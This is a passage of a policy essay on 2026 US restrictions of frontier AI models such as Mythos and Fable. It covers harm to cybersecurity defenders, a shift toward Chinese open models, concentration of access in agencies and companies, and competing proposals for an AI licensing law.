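The security leaders who protested in June, led by Alex Stamos, argued that comparable abilities were already available elsewhere, so the shutdown took tools from defenders without removing the risk. Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity", as quoted by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Defenders need the same help from a model that attackers do, because they constantly look for flaws, fix them and test the fixes.

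Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of Mythos Preview. He also writes that by late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, but developers had patched only 97 of the flaws, about 6 percent.

That backlog suggests that losing a bug-finding model for 18 days did many defenders little harm, since they already knew of more flaws than they could fix. But it also shows how much an attacker with a similar model might find. Krikorian sensibly concludes that people to sort and repair flaws are in short supply. Mozilla had early access to the model and so has an interest in keeping such access open, but its argument about repairs does not depend on that interest.

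The complaint is convincing about the shutdown. Attackers who had been using Fable 5 lost it too, but they had alternatives with weaker safeguards, while the vetted defenders lost Mythos 5, which no ordinary attacker was supposed to have. The complaint is less convincing about the months before June, when Mythos Preview was available only to members of Project Glasswing and confinement gave those defenders a head start. Confinement did much less for a small hospital outside the program, which depended on software companies to find and fix flaws for it. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore propose that allied countries' cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and the teams that respond to cyberattacks should keep access even when governments restrict a model.

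### Do ad hoc controls help Chinese suppliers?

The Peterson Institute, an economic policy think tank, argued in July 2026 that ad hoc American controls on AI models could help China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite it when they warn that restricting a model by letter, without explanation, creates uncertainty and pushes users toward rival suppliers. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* reports that European and Asian customers are looking for more predictable suppliers, and says that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model. A company that has already downloaded the weights can keep running them, though its own government could make that illegal.

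The argument is plausible, but it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. Chinese open models were already gaining users because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and a company that switched in July may already have been planning to in May. The Diffusion Rule would probably have helped Chinese suppliers less, because foreign customers could have kept using American models over the internet. It would mainly have pushed away customers who insisted on running their own copy.

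Chinese models are not a fully safe alternative either. Beijing could make future releases harder, and in July 2026 reports emerged that Washington was considering limits on access to Chinese open models. A group representing 179 founders and companies protested, as did a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. The coalition argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. If Washington restricted both its own closed models and the use of Chinese open ones, it could cut a dependent country off from both its first choice and its fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of open models' weights instead of relying on a download site.

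### Who holds the withheld ability

When a government keeps a model from everyone else, the developer and any agency given access can still use it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had used Mythos to help find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, presumably for future attacks. Under the June 2 executive order, the NSA's director also decides which models qualify for early government review. An agency that wants to use a hacking model offensively has a reason to want few others to have it, so the agency is a poor choice as the only judge of how dangerous the model is.

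The US government has protected itself against the kind of dependence that allies complained about. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national security agencies to get models from several suppliers and keep control over how the models operate.

Companies have a similar power over their customers. Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing. When it released Fable 5, it secretly used a weaker model to answer requests that looked like distillation attempts, the Stimson Center reports. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible two days later. In Évian, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met separately with many heads of state, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron had discussed options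 for European access with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Abolishing the government's list would leave these choices to a few companies, which do not owe excluded customers an appeal either.

The Diffusion Rule concentrated power differently, by mainly restricting possession of the weights while leaving hosted access largely open. The Polish telephone company could have used the most powerful American model, but only on the developer's servers and at the developer's price. Closed developers seldom sell copies anyway, so the rule would mostly have reinforced their existing business model. But a customer without its own copy is easier to cut off, as the June letter showed.

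### A published rule or a private letter

An American hospital that wanted Mythos 5 at the end of June 2026 but was not on Lutnick's list would have had no published criteria to meet and no formal way to appeal. With a published rule, the hospital could have seen which requirement it failed to meet and perhaps fixed the problem. Other developers could have checked whether the rule covered their models, and Congress could have compared the approvals with the criteria. Publishing the rule would have made favoritism easier to spot, though it would not have prevented it.

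A fair rule must be published, set criteria that an applicant can meet, and include a way to contest a refusal. BIS published its list of favored countries in 2025, but nothing a Polish company did could have moved Poland onto it. Krikorian asks for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to challenge the decision and independent checks on it.

Officials sometimes have good reason to keep evidence secret, since publishing the details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But they could show it privately to the developer and an independent reviewer. A purely verbal account, like the one Anthropic says it got in June, is hard to check or dispute.

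### Proposals for a licensing law

Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes the 2026 arrangements as a "de-facto licensing regime" in which officials decide which models the public may use. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, the government has to improvise with export controls because no comprehensive federal law covers AI. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process. Only days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

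The main proposals differ in what they would let officials do and in how they would limit them:

| Proposal | Power over models | Limits on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, in Rozenshtein's account | Block or deter the deployment of a model with unacceptable risks | Outside assessment and protection against political favoritism |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Require government tests of safeguards, but no license | Developers partly liable by default if misuse causes serious harm |
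| Krikorian | Switch off a model that crosses a stated threshold | Written reasons, a way to contest them and independent checks |
| Woodward and Rogoyski | Restrict access under published criteria | Consultation with allies, exemptions and remedies |

The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether BIS can regulate hosted access. It could only partly replace these proposals, however, because wider power does not by itself determine which models officials should restrict or give developers a way to appeal. The bill extends ECRA, so that statute's limits on court review would presumably still apply.

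Hendrycks and his co-authors prefer liability because the best safeguards may change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Liability works well when a company can pay for the harm it causes, but a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer without compensating the victims. Kapoor and Narayanan object to licensing because they think governments tend to expand such powers, and they ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop. Amodei's company could also afford the assessments he proposes more easily than a small competitor could.

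Congress could meet some of these objections by making each restriction expire after a few months unless officials showed that the model still gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere. It could also give the decision to a body that does not use the models for intelligence work, and set a short deadline for appeals. Such a law would also let officials restrict Americans' access to a model openly, rather than through a rule about foreigners.

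An expiry date would not work for every decision. If officials approve the sale of a copy too early, they cannot get the weights back, so it makes sense to require permission before the transfer. With hosted access, a regulator can let the service start, order the developer to fix a problem and shut the model down if the fix fails.
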